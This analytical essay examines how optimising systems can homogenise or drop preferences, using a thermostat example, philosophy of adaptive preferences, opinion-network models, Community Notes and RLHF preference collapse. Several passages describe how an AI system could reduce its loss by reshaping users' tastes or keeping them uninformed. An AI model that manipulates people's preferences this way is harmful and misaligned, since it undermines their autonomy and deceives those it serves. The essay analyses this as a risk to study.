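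Russell told Gardels that even a simple utilitarian AI, which maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, would respect a plurality of values. An action that affected only Chinese people, or only Americans, would reflect that group's preferences. An action that affected both groups would require trade-offs, whoever made the decision.

Those trade-offs account for the loss that remains in the office. Even a perfect model of each colleague's taste doesn't help Ines or Ruth if there is only one thermostat. Separate models serve different preferences only where the outputs can also be separate. A language model can often meet that condition because it answers each user individually, yet developers commonly train it on pooled judgements. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that pooling optimises for an "average user"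 who may not exist. Similarly, if half of an office liked 18 degrees and the other half 24, a setting of 21 would suit nobody.

Gârbacea also argues that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true in the office example if extra thermostats are free. Ines and Ruth each avoid a discomfort of 9, and Omar is no worse off. Separate thermostats also remove the incentive to make tastes more alike, because once everyone has the temperature they like, changing a taste has a drawback and reduces no discomfort.

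But that is only true if every preference costs the same to satisfy. Suppose that each colleague has a separate room, that heating a room costs the square of the number of degrees above 18, and that *c* is still 1. If the system leaves tastes alone, it does best by underheating, with Omar's room at 19.5 degrees and Ruth's at 21, for a total loss of 22.5 including heating. If it can influence tastes, it can reduce the total to 15 by moving Omar's preferred temperature to 20 and Ruth's to 22, and heating their rooms to 19 and 20. The system has moved people towards 18 degrees because that is the cheapest temperature to provide, and the spread of their tastes has fallen from 18 to 8.

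Preferences can also shift toward options with a smaller penalty without becoming more alike. If each degree of heating carried a flat penalty of 2 points, the best policy would lower everyone's preferred temperature by one degree, to 17, 20 and 23, leaving the differences between the three people unchanged.

For a company, the cheapest preferences to satisfy may be those that its existing products already meet, or those that are easiest to predict. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* asserts that algorithms which select content to maximise clicks learn to make people more predictable. It cites only a magazine article in support, so the claim is better read as a warning than as a finding. Russell adds that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. People can become more predictable without becoming more alike. For example, a platform could make one reader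 reliably left-wing and another reliably right-wing, which would make both easier to predict while moving their preferences further apart.

Russell's principles do not yet rule this out. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, and a machine could do that either by heating Ruth's room or by changing her taste. He says that ensuring AI systems have no incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy is an unsolved practical problem. Researchers formalised this incentive for recommender systems in 2022, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Separate models may make the problem worse, since a system that models Ruth's preferences accurately may also be able to persuade her. Gârbacea counts psychological manipulation among the dangers of personalisation, but thinks that developers can manage it by limiting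 how far a system adapts.

### Removing a desire instead of satisfying it

Isaiah Berlin met the same difficulty in defining freedom. He had earlier described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he pointed out that by this definition he could increase freedom "as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". He could make people free by conditioning them out of any desires he had decided not to satisfy. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on the options open to people, including those they don't currently want. If Ruth has come to like 21 degrees, she is equally comfortable with or without her own thermostat, but she is freer with one. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of freedom, though this doesn't show that anything is wrong with Ruth's comfort.

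In *Sour Grapes: Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster asked why social choices should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Someone who counts only satisfied desires must say that the fox loses nothing by going without them. Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously adjust them to what is available. According to the preface to the 2016 edition of his book *Sour Grapes*, if only satisfaction matters, changing a desire to fit the world should be as good as changing the world to fit the desire.

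Ruth could come to like 21 degrees in several ways. The loss falls by the same amount in each case, but Elster would judge them differently. She might get used to it without noticing because she cannot turn up the heating, which would be an adaptive preference. She might decide to stop minding the cold and train herself, as a Stoic would. Elster called this character planning and thought that it could be fully autonomous. She might try 21 degrees for the first time and discover that she works better, which is ordinary learning. Or somebody else might set out to change her taste, which is manipulation, and Elster condemned that outright.

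On Elster's definitions, an AI system that changed people's tastes to reduce its loss would be manipulating them. A fixed default that people slowly got used to would produce adaptive preferences, even if nobody intended it. Elster doubted that rulers could instil desires in their subjects at will, and thought that resignation explained much of what looked like successful indoctrination. But the rulers he wrote about could not adjust their message to each subject's reactions.

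Elster's test for telling adaptation from learning is whether the change reverses. If Ruth gets her own thermostat and is soon back at 24 degrees, she had probably only adapted. If she keeps it at 21, she may have learned something about what suits her. Elster admitted that the test is imperfect, because a change caused by addiction may not reverse either.

Elster pressed his objection with the example of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers were content with very little, and industry made them richer but raised their hopes even faster, leaving them less satisfied. Anyone who only adds up satisfaction has to prefer the village. Elster found this unacceptable because the villagers' new wants were more their own, and he thought a large gain in autonomy could outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. Something similar could happen in the office. Suppose Ines and Ruth have both adapted to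 21 degrees, and a visitor mentions a building where everyone has their own thermostat. If they then remember what they used to like, the loss rises from 0 to 18, so a system that minimised the loss would do best if nobody ever told them about such a building.

Elster's argument relies on a distinction between autonomous and other wants, which he conceded he could not define. Some adaptation also seems harmless or wise. A runner who turns to chess after an injury has adjusted to fewer options, and may be glad of it on reflection. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) offers a standard that allows for such cases. It contrasts satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced with the flourishing that comes from an informed commitment, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. By this standard, Ruth's new taste is more suspect if the system has also made it hard for her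 to go back.

John Rawls objected to the view of people that underlies such trade-offs. To add up people's well-being, utilitarians need a way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (1982), Rawls examined a proposal to do this with a single function that every citizen accepts. The function scores a person's whole situation, including her desires and character as well as her possessions, so she can raise her score by changing what she wants. Harsanyi's theorem, by contrast, takes each person's preferences as given.

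Rawls called people who would live by such a function "bare persons". They would give up any conviction, attachment or loyalty if that promised greater overall satisfaction. To show what this leaves out, he imagined a society in which one group values beauty, gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while another values self-discipline, risk and rivalry. Each group finds the other's way of life distasteful. Bare persons would adopt whichever life the function scored higher. Rawls thought that real people judge from within their own commitments, and that a person without any would not be leading a life of her own.

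This objection is strong when the preference being changed is part of someone's character or faith, but weak when it is the temperature Ruth likes. Rawls also acknowledged that he had only traced the consequences of the utilitarian view, not shown that it was false or incoherent.

Rawls thought that people should sometimes adapt. He held that justice gives citizens fair shares of what he called primary goods, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, but does not guarantee equal satisfaction. Someone with expensive tastes has to manage on her share, because people can revise their aims over time. If heating is costly, Ruth may have to choose between paying for it and learning to like a cooler room. A cost-cutting system would move her taste in the same direction, but on Rawls's view she is the one responsible for changing it.

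### Compromise, schooling, standards and acquired tastes

Preference homogenisation can have any cause, so a case counts if people's rankings have changed and are closer together as a result, whether or not the change was good.

Suppose the three colleagues talk it over and settle on 21 degrees. This has not homogenised their tastes, which are the same as before. The loss is still 18, and Ruth would still turn up the heating in a room of her own. The compromise could look like homogenisation in a survey, because all three might now say that the office should be at 21 degrees. Ruth may even have sincerely changed her mind about that after hearing how badly Ines works in the heat. In that case, their preferences about the shared room have converged, but not their preferences about their own comfort. Anyone who claims that preferences have homogenised therefore has to specify which options people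 are ranking.

Schooling is harder to classify because it can make children's preferences either more varied or more alike. Children who learn to read can find out about lives unlike their parents', but a common curriculum can bring their preferences closer together, as some governments have intended. Alesina, Giuliano and Reich (2021), in *Nation-Building and Education*, treat mass primary education as a policy for homogenising a population. In their model, rulers have the strongest incentive to homogenise when they face a threat of democracy. They support the model with episodes from the nineteenth century and with correlations across many countries from 1925 to 2014, which they describe as only suggestive. Schooling counts as homogenisation where it leaves pupils' preferences more alike than they would otherwise have been. To test for this, researchers would need to compare pupils with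 children who had a different education. Comparing the same pupils before and after school would not be enough, because young children have not yet formed most of the preferences in question.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI system may shift a person's preferences relative to a baseline, and suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. Such limits could protect individual pupils from heavy influence, but they would not necessarily prevent homogenisation. In the office example, a limit of two degrees per person would still let the system move Ines and Ruth 1.5 degrees each towards each other, closing three quarters of the gap between them. The same limit would forbid raising everyone's preferred temperature by three degrees, although that would leave their differences intact.

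A shared technical standard usually makes behaviour uniform without homogenising preferences. Nearly everyone in a country buys appliances with the same type of plug because it fits the sockets. People wanted a plug that fits before there was a standard, and an engineer who thinks another design is safer can still think so while using the common one. Her preferred design is the one she would choose if both were equally common. If it disappears from the shops, she is worse served, but her preference has not changed. Years of using the standard plug might eventually change it, and the standard would then have led to homogenisation through an acquired taste.

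A taste acquired by exposure counts as homogenisation if it brings people's tastes closer together. Suppose Ruth spends a year at 21 degrees and comes to prefer it, even when she could have 24 for the same price. The three tastes are now 18, 21 and 21, and the spread has fallen from 18 to 6. This counts whether she learned something or merely adapted, and whether or not anyone intended it. Exposure can also move tastes further apart. If Omar had instead spent the year in a warmer office and come to like 24 degrees, the tastes would be 18, 24 and 24, and the spread would have risen to 24. A change in who is present can be mistaken for either effect. If Ruth left and someone who likes 21 degrees took her desk, tastes in the office would be more uniform although nobody's taste had changed.

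## What happens when a system minimises disagreement

The thermostat in the office changed each colleague's taste separately, but people also influence one another. Social media platforms have some control over this, because they choose whose posts each user sees. A platform that set out to reduce disagreement could bring its users' opinions together, or it could keep people who disagree apart. Which it does depends largely on what it counts as disagreement.

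### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Most mathematical research on this question uses a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It treats a population as a network of people with ties of varying strength, and gives each person two opinions on a single issue, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Her innate opinion is the one she would hold without any influence from others, and it never changes. Her expressed opinion is the one she voices. At every step, her new expressed opinion is a weighted average of her own innate opinion and the opinions that her neighbours in the network last expressed:

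$$z_i(t+1)=\frac{s_i+\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,z_j(t)}{1+\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the innate opinion of person *i*, *z*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is her expressed opinion at step *t*, and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of her tie to person *j*. Her innate opinion always has a weight of 1, so a neighbour with a tie of strength 1 counts just as much. This is the simpler of two versions with the same name, although *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) points out that they are not mathematically equivalent.

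Suppose Maya's innate opinion is +1, Tom's is −1, and their tie has a strength of 0.5. Both start by expressing their innate opinions. After one step, Maya's expressed opinion is (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.33, and Tom's is −0.33. Tom now pulls her down less, so the next step takes her back up to 0.56. The steps get smaller, and they settle at 0.5 and −0.5. With a tie of strength *w*, they settle at plus and minus 1/(1 + 2*w*).

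Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, measure three things once opinions have settled. Disagreement, *D*, is the squared difference between two connected people's expressed opinions, multiplied by the strength of their tie and added up over all ties. Polarisation, *P*, is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the mean opinion:

$$D=\sum_{\text{ties }(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(z_i-z_j)^2 \qquad\qquad P=\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)^2$$

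Internal conflict is the sum of the squared differences between people's expressed and innate opinions. For Maya and Tom, disagreement is 4*w*/(1 + 2*w*)² and polarisation is 2/(1 + 2*w*)².

| Tie strength *w* | Expressed opinions | Disagreement | Polarisation | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.11 and −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.58 |

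Disagreement peaks at a tie strength of 0.5 and falls as the tie gets weaker or stronger. If the platform cuts the tie, disagreement is zero because Maya and Tom no longer hear from each other, though their opinions are as far apart as they can be. If it strengthens the tie to 4, disagreement falls because they now say nearly the same thing. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (Yi and Patterson, 2019) describes both outcomes for larger networks. Minimising disagreement alone can produce consensus inside each group and a wide gap between groups, while strengthening every tie without limit brings the whole population to one opinion.

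If the platform minimised polarisation instead, it would strengthen the tie as far as it could, and if it minimised internal conflict, it would cut the tie and let both people say what they think. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also defines controversy, the sum of everyone's squared opinions. If Maya and Tom both held an opinion of +1, they would have no disagreement and no polarisation, but a controversy of 2. A system that minimised controversy would push them towards neutrality even though they already agreed.

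These goals also conflict. *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) defines a person's stress as her own internal conflict plus her disagreement with her neighbours. According to a conservation law that Chitra and Musco use, polarisation, internal conflict and twice the disagreement always add up to the spread of innate opinions, which is 2 for Maya and Tom. Each tie adds to the stress of two people, so the last two terms together are the population's total stress. Any change to the network that reduces polarisation must therefore raise total stress by the same amount. This is partly an artefact of the definition, under which a person with no ties has no stress, and which leaves out the benefits of company and of learning from a friend. Still, at a tie strength of 4 Maya says 0.11 instead of 1, and neither disagreement nor polarisation includes a penalty for that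 shift.

### A platform that reweights ties

Chitra and Musco used the model to study filter bubbles, the activist Eli Pariser's term for the narrow selection of views that personalised feeds give people. They added a network administrator, which represents a platform's recommendation algorithm. In each round the users' opinions settle, and then the administrator changes the strength of ties to reduce disagreement. It can change the network only by a limited amount, and it has to keep each person's total tie strength the same, because a platform doesn't want people to spend less time on it. If it weakens Maya's tie with Tom, it has to strengthen her ties with other people by the same amount.

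The administrator takes everyone's current opinions as given. If opinions stay fixed, strengthening a tie always adds disagreement, at a rate equal to the squared gap between the two people's opinions. The administrator therefore never tries to merge opinions by strengthening ties. Instead, it shifts weight to ties between people who already agree, and users, who now hear less from the other side, drift back towards their innate opinions.

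Chitra and Musco ran this process on a network of 548 Twitter users who had discussed the 2013 Delhi elections, and on one of 556 users of Reddit's politics forum. Changing 40% of the tie weight increased polarisation more than 40-fold. With a limit of 0.5 on the size of the change relative to the original network, polarisation rose about 60-fold on Twitter and about 700-fold on Reddit.

Much of this increase reflects how little polarisation there was to begin with. When opinions range from −1 to 1, polarisation cannot exceed the number of users, so it could rise 700-fold only if the Reddit users' opinions started within about 0.04 of the mean, on a root-mean-square average. The results also come from simulations, although the networks are based on real data. Chitra and Musco estimated users' expressed opinions with software that scored the sentiment of their posts, then inferred their innate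 opinions by running the model backwards. In the Reddit network, a tie means only that two users had both posted in at least two of the same other forums.

Disagreement on Reddit also rose unless the limit was above about 0.7, so the administrator often failed to reduce it. The table suggests a reason. When a strong tie has already brought two people close together, weakening it from 4 to 0.5 raises disagreement from 0.20 to 0.5. Disagreement starts to fall only when the tie weakens further.

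Chitra and Musco call this kind of agreement a fragile consensus. They analysed random networks with two equal groups whose innate opinions are +1 and −1. If each person has on average *k* ties to the other group, polarisation per person is roughly 1/(1 + 2*k*)². This is the same formula as for Maya and Tom, and it does not depend on the number of ties within each group. Polarisation rises about 3.6-fold if *k* falls from ten to five, and 49-fold if *k* falls from ten to one.

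*Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) notes, though, that in this model a platform cannot make a population's opinions more polarised overall than its innate opinions, which are the ones people would hold without any influence. Individuals can still become more extreme. For example, two people with innate opinions of 0 and +1 and a tie of strength 1 settle at 0.33 and 0.67, so the neutral one moves away from neutrality. But nobody's expressed opinion can go beyond the most extreme innate opinions in the network.

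Chitra and Musco also propose a remedy: penalising the administrator for concentrating weight on a few ties. The administrator then spreads its changes over many ties, and polarisation rises by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%. The administrator gives up the reduction in disagreement it wanted, but moderate changes had not reduced disagreement on Reddit anyway.

### Minimising polarisation as well

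A platform could instead minimise the sum of polarisation and disagreement. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) illustrates this with three people whose innate opinions are 0, 0 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A platform can recommend one tie of strength 1. If it connects the two people who agree, disagreement is 0 and polarisation is 0.667. If it connects one of them to the person who disagrees, those two people's expressed opinions become 1/3 and 2/3. Disagreement is then 0.111 and polarisation is 0.222, so the sum is half as large as with the first tie.

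The calculation lets opinions change in response to the network, which reverses the incentive. Strengthening a tie now reduces the total, again at a rate equal to the squared gap between the two people's opinions. The total therefore falls fastest when the tie between the people who differ most is strengthened, which is the tie that Chitra and Musco's administrator would weaken first.

Musco and colleagues calculated which networks would minimise the sum of polarisation and disagreement among the same Twitter and Reddit users, keeping total tie strength constant. These networks had no clear division into two camps and looked closer to random. For the Reddit users, Musco and colleagues report that the sum fell from 138.02 to 0.0022, about 60,000-fold.

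That factor is probably wrong. By the conservation law, polarisation and disagreement together cannot exceed the spread of innate opinions, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most a quarter of the number of people. For the 548 Twitter users the limit is 137, yet Musco and colleagues report a starting value of 199.84. The Reddit figure is just below its limit of 139, which would mean that users were split between the two extremes and hardly influenced each other, but Chitra and Musco's results imply that the same users were close to consensus. Musco and colleagues may have calculated the starting values without subtracting the mean opinion. The direction of their result doesn't depend on these values, since the three-person example and the general proof both support it.

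They also consider keeping the network fixed and changing people's innate opinions, as targeted advertising might. An algorithm with a limited budget of opinion change chooses whose opinions to alter. On both real networks, expressed opinions moved closer to the average as the budget grew. For Maya and Tom, shifting their innate opinions to 0.5 and −0.5 would cut both disagreement and polarisation to a quarter without changing their tie. If opinions represent preferences, this is preference homogenisation, and a system designed only to minimise the total would do nothing to avoid it. *Rebalancing Social Feed* (2023) warns that minimising polarisation directly may infringe on users' freedom of expression and even backfire.

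Recent work has mostly extended the calculations and simulations. Sun and colleagues developed a faster way to choose which ties to add to a large network. In the simulations in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), recommending contacts with similar opinions split people into two groups of about the same size. Recommending contacts with similar connections instead produced a close-knit majority and many small opposing communities. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models users and a recommender that respond to each other, and finds that balancing diversity against personalisation counteracts opinion clustering. None of these studies tests whether real people's opinions would change in the same way.

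### Ranking by approval across groups

Some platforms reward content that people on both sides of a division approve of, which researchers call bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which to show. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studies what happened when X replaced majority rule with a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022.

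The algorithm models each rating using how lenient the rater is, how helpful the note is, and how well the note's slant matches the rater's own position. It infers all of these from past ratings; X doesn't ask raters about their politics. X shows notes whose helpfulness score is high enough. Suppose 90 raters lean one way and 10 the other, and a note pleases all of the 90 and none of the 10. Its 90% approval would pass the old majority rule, which required 84%. The bridging algorithm can attribute much of that approval to slant. In a simplified version with only slant and helpfulness, the note's score would be the average of the two groups' approval rates, or 50%. A note that everyone in both groups liked would score 100%.

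This rule selects content without requiring anyone to change their mind, but it may still have changed how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, so they had not simply become friendlier.

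The algorithm estimates positions from ratings, so contributors may have changed how they rate without changing their opinions. They had reason to do so, because a banner told them that majority rule had ended, and new contributors must build a record of ratings that match the eventual consensus before they can write notes. The number of contributors was also growing, and other things about the platform may have changed at the same time. The study covers only the people who rate notes, a small and unusual group compared with those who read them.

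A large field experiment offers better evidence about ordinary users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.

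Across the five alternatives together, affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, it has risen by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The effect is small but perhaps worthwhile if a platform could produce it for everyone. However, when Stray and colleagues examined the alternatives separately, only two had a statistically significant effect, and Diverse Approval was not one of them. One of the two promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from reliable sources. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, had found no effect on political attitudes.

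Affective polarisation also differs from the polarisation in the network models. Republicans and Democrats could come to dislike each other less while disagreeing about taxes as much as before. The experiment found some change in how users felt about the parties, but that is not evidence that their political preferences became more alike. On present evidence, ranking by cross-group approval mainly affects which content users see. It might also influence raters' behaviour, but nobody has shown that it changes readers' opinions.

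It also has limited opportunity to do so. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that X publishes only about 10% of the notes people write. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, while a post gets half its reposts in about 6 hours. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X carried no note (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026). Notes on polarising posts seem less likely to win approval from both sides, so the rule tends to publish the fewest notes on the most divisive subjects. A platform could publish more notes by lowering its standard, but it would also publish more if its raters became more alike.

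### What the models leave out

Network models of this kind usually place opinions on a single line. If Maya and Tom disagree about immigration but agree about nearly everything else, weakening their tie would also deprive them of the conversations in which they agree. Cross-group approval has a related weakness, since a note that satisfies both left and right may still misrepresent a religious minority with members in both camps. An algorithm that accounts for only one main division could miss that minority's objections.

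*Towards Consensus* (2022) points out that the Friedkin-Johnsen model also assumes that influence always brings people's opinions closer together. If people sometimes recoil from views they dislike, connecting those who differ most could be the worst thing a platform could do. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) shows how exposure across groups can increase polarisation when people recoil in this way. It also acknowledges that controlled experiments have found little evidence of such recoil, and that exposure to opposing views has sometimes reduced hostility.

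Measuring polarisation by the spread of opinions can give very different populations the same score. If half of a hundred people hold an opinion of 0.2 and the other half hold −0.2, polarisation is 4. It is also 4 if 96 people are neutral, two are at +1 and two are at −1. A system that minimised this number would treat a mild general division and a handful of extremists as equally bad.

More seriously, the model cannot represent a lasting change in what people think, because innate opinions never change. If the platform restores the original ties, everyone's expressed opinion returns to where it was. In real life, people may come to believe what they keep saying. Suppose that each time opinions settle, Maya's and Tom's expressed opinions become their new innate ones. With a tie of strength 0.5, their opinions would halve each time, reaching about 0.03 and −0.03 after five rounds. Without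 a tie, they would stay at +1 and −1. Any tie, however weak, would eventually bring them to the same opinion, so the difference between separating people and connecting them would be much larger than the original model implies.

It is also unclear which of the two opinions corresponds to a preference. If preferences are patterns of choice, the expressed opinion is the better match, and a strong tie homogenises preferences. If they are states of mind, the innate opinion may be closer, and the same tie produces only conformity. Many opinions are not preferences. Two parents may disagree about whether a vaccine is safe while both want their children to stay healthy. If one persuades the other, their opinions and their preferences about vaccination converge, but they valued the same thing all along.

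## How training on pooled preferences drops minority preferences

RLHF can train a language model to give nearly uniform answers even though the raters remain divided. Xiao and colleagues consider a population that is almost evenly split. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a reward model that has learned this split exactly scores the more popular answer about 0.04 points higher. If developers then train the language model only to maximise its average score, it does best by always giving the more popular answer, so nearly half the raters never get the one they prefer.

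In this example the reward model is perfect, but training still drops the minority's preference because maximising an average means always choosing the option with the highest average. Other researchers had often blamed such results on reward models that were too simple or badly fitted.

### How strongly the majority wins

In practice, the penalty in RLHF, with its weight β, stops the language model from giving one answer every time. At the best balance of score and penalty, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This condition leads to a simple solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times *e* to the power of its score divided by β:

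$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, the solution is easier to read as odds. If 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea, the trained model's odds of suggesting coffee are:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{coffee})}{\pi(\text{tea})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{tea})}\times\left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

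| Coffee's share before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.92% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 99.995% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' 70/30 split only if it initially suggests coffee and tea equally often and β is 1. With β still at 1, a model that starts at 80% coffee ends up suggesting tea only about 10% of the time, because its initial odds of suggesting coffee are multiplied by the raters' odds of preferring it. A model that starts at 20% coffee still suggests tea more often after training, despite the majority's preference for coffee, because the penalty keeps it close to its initial behaviour. With β at 0.1, the starting point hardly matters and tea almost disappears.

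β is usually small, between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They calculate that at 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999/0.0001 split in the model's outputs. A 51/49 split becomes about 60/40 at 0.1 and about 98/2 at 0.01.

These percentages describe the target of training, which a model may not reach. Developers often stop training early, and Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the imbalance, though it doesn't change the target. The size of β means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling both gives the same model. The percentages assume scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a company that rescales its scores or combines several reward signals will get different percentages.

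Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" only for the extreme case, which they trace to the starting model. If that model almost never gives one of two answers, penalising departures from the model during training keeps that answer rare, whatever the raters think. They sampled pairs of answers from two small starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the models usually assigned nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were far more even.

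That finding is weaker evidence about viewpoints than it looks. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each piece, so longer texts are much less probable than shorter ones. Two answers both recommending coffee, one in ten words and the other in a hundred, would show the same extreme imbalance. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance they found.

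### Matching the raters' shares

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is preference matching, which means training a model to give each answer as often as the reward model predicts that raters would choose it. They asked what developers would have to add to the score to get this result, and solved a differential equation to find out. Apart from terms that make no difference to training, only one addition works, the negative logarithm of the answer's own probability:

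$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The new term gives rarer answers a larger bonus. If the model suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, coffee gets a bonus of 0.36 and tea gets 1.20. The bonuses raise coffee's score from 0.85 and tea's from 0 to about 1.2 each, so shifting probability between them gains nothing and the model stays at 70/30. The average bonus across the model's answers is their entropy, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

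The method failed when Xiao and colleagues first applied it to real text, because the bonus for rarity also rewarded meaningless strings of words, which vastly outnumber sensible answers. Perplexity, which is usually lower for more natural text, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They therefore restricted the bonus to answers to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

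With this change, they reported improvements of 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. These percentages are reductions in the gap between how often the language model gives each of two answers and how often the reward model predicts that raters would choose it. The measure uses the reward model's predictions in place of people's choices, and nobody checked the answers with a new group of raters. The Llama figure comes from training with β at 1. With β at 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the gap shrank only from 1.53 to 1.33, or about 13%.

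Slocum and colleagues later took a similar approach. They point out that the usual penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers spread out, and that a single weight, β, controls both effects. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the spread its own weight, α. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a model that starts at 80% coffee ends up at about 73%, close to the raters' 70%.

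They found that such settings lowered the quality of the text in practice, so they recommend something in between. In one of their examples, α is twice β. If β is 0.1, that setting still turns a 70/30 split into about 98.6% against 1.4%. The setting did make a model's short stories about a doctor more varied. The model trained in the standard way kept reusing the same name for the doctor, and making its word choices more random produced garbled text.

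The more recent *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, as in the 51/49 example, rather than to the penalty. It proposes correcting the reward itself.

Matching the raters' shares is not always desirable. If 30% of raters choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matched them would give that answer 30% of the time, so Xiao and colleagues require matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Some disagreement is also just error, which favouring the majority filters out.

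Even for tastes, matching the population's mix of preferences can please fewer people than always following the majority. Suppose 70% of users prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, and the model suggests coffee to a random 70% of users and tea to the rest. Coffee drinkers get their preference 70% of the time and tea drinkers 30% of the time, so 58% of suggestions suit the person who receives them. Always suggesting coffee would suit 70%, though a matched model represents the population better than a collapsed one. Only a model that tailors its suggestions to each user, or offers both drinks, can please nearly everyone. Matching does ensure that some users are still offered tea, which matters if people learn what they like from what they are offered.

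### One score for several groups

A split between two answers at least survives in the reward model, as the gap between two scores. With three or more answers, a single score for each can lose the pattern of disagreement altogether. Suppose that raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Coffee | Water | Tea |
| 25% | Tea | Water | Coffee |
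| 24% | Water | Tea | Coffee |

Raters prefer coffee to water by 51 to 49 and coffee to tea by the same margin. They prefer water to tea by 75 to 25. If they compare every pair equally often, coffee wins 51% of its comparisons, water wins 62% and tea wins 37%. Water therefore gets the highest score, although an absolute majority of raters would rather have coffee.

Ranking options by their average share of wins is a voting method called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry reward model always ranks answers this way if it has unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any answer. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them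 by actual win rate. The result has a long history in statistics, and Siththaranjan and co-authors restated it for RLHF in 2024. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. This can help a system that serves everyone avoid answers that many people dislike, but critics have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Training the language model then enlarges the advantage of broadly acceptable options. In the drinks example, water's best-fitting score is about 0.30 points above coffee's and 0.69 above tea's. A model that starts out equally likely to suggest each drink and is trained with β at 0.1 will suggest water about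 95% of the time, coffee about 5% and tea about 0.1%. The loss therefore extends beyond minority preferences, since coffee is the favourite of 51% of raters.

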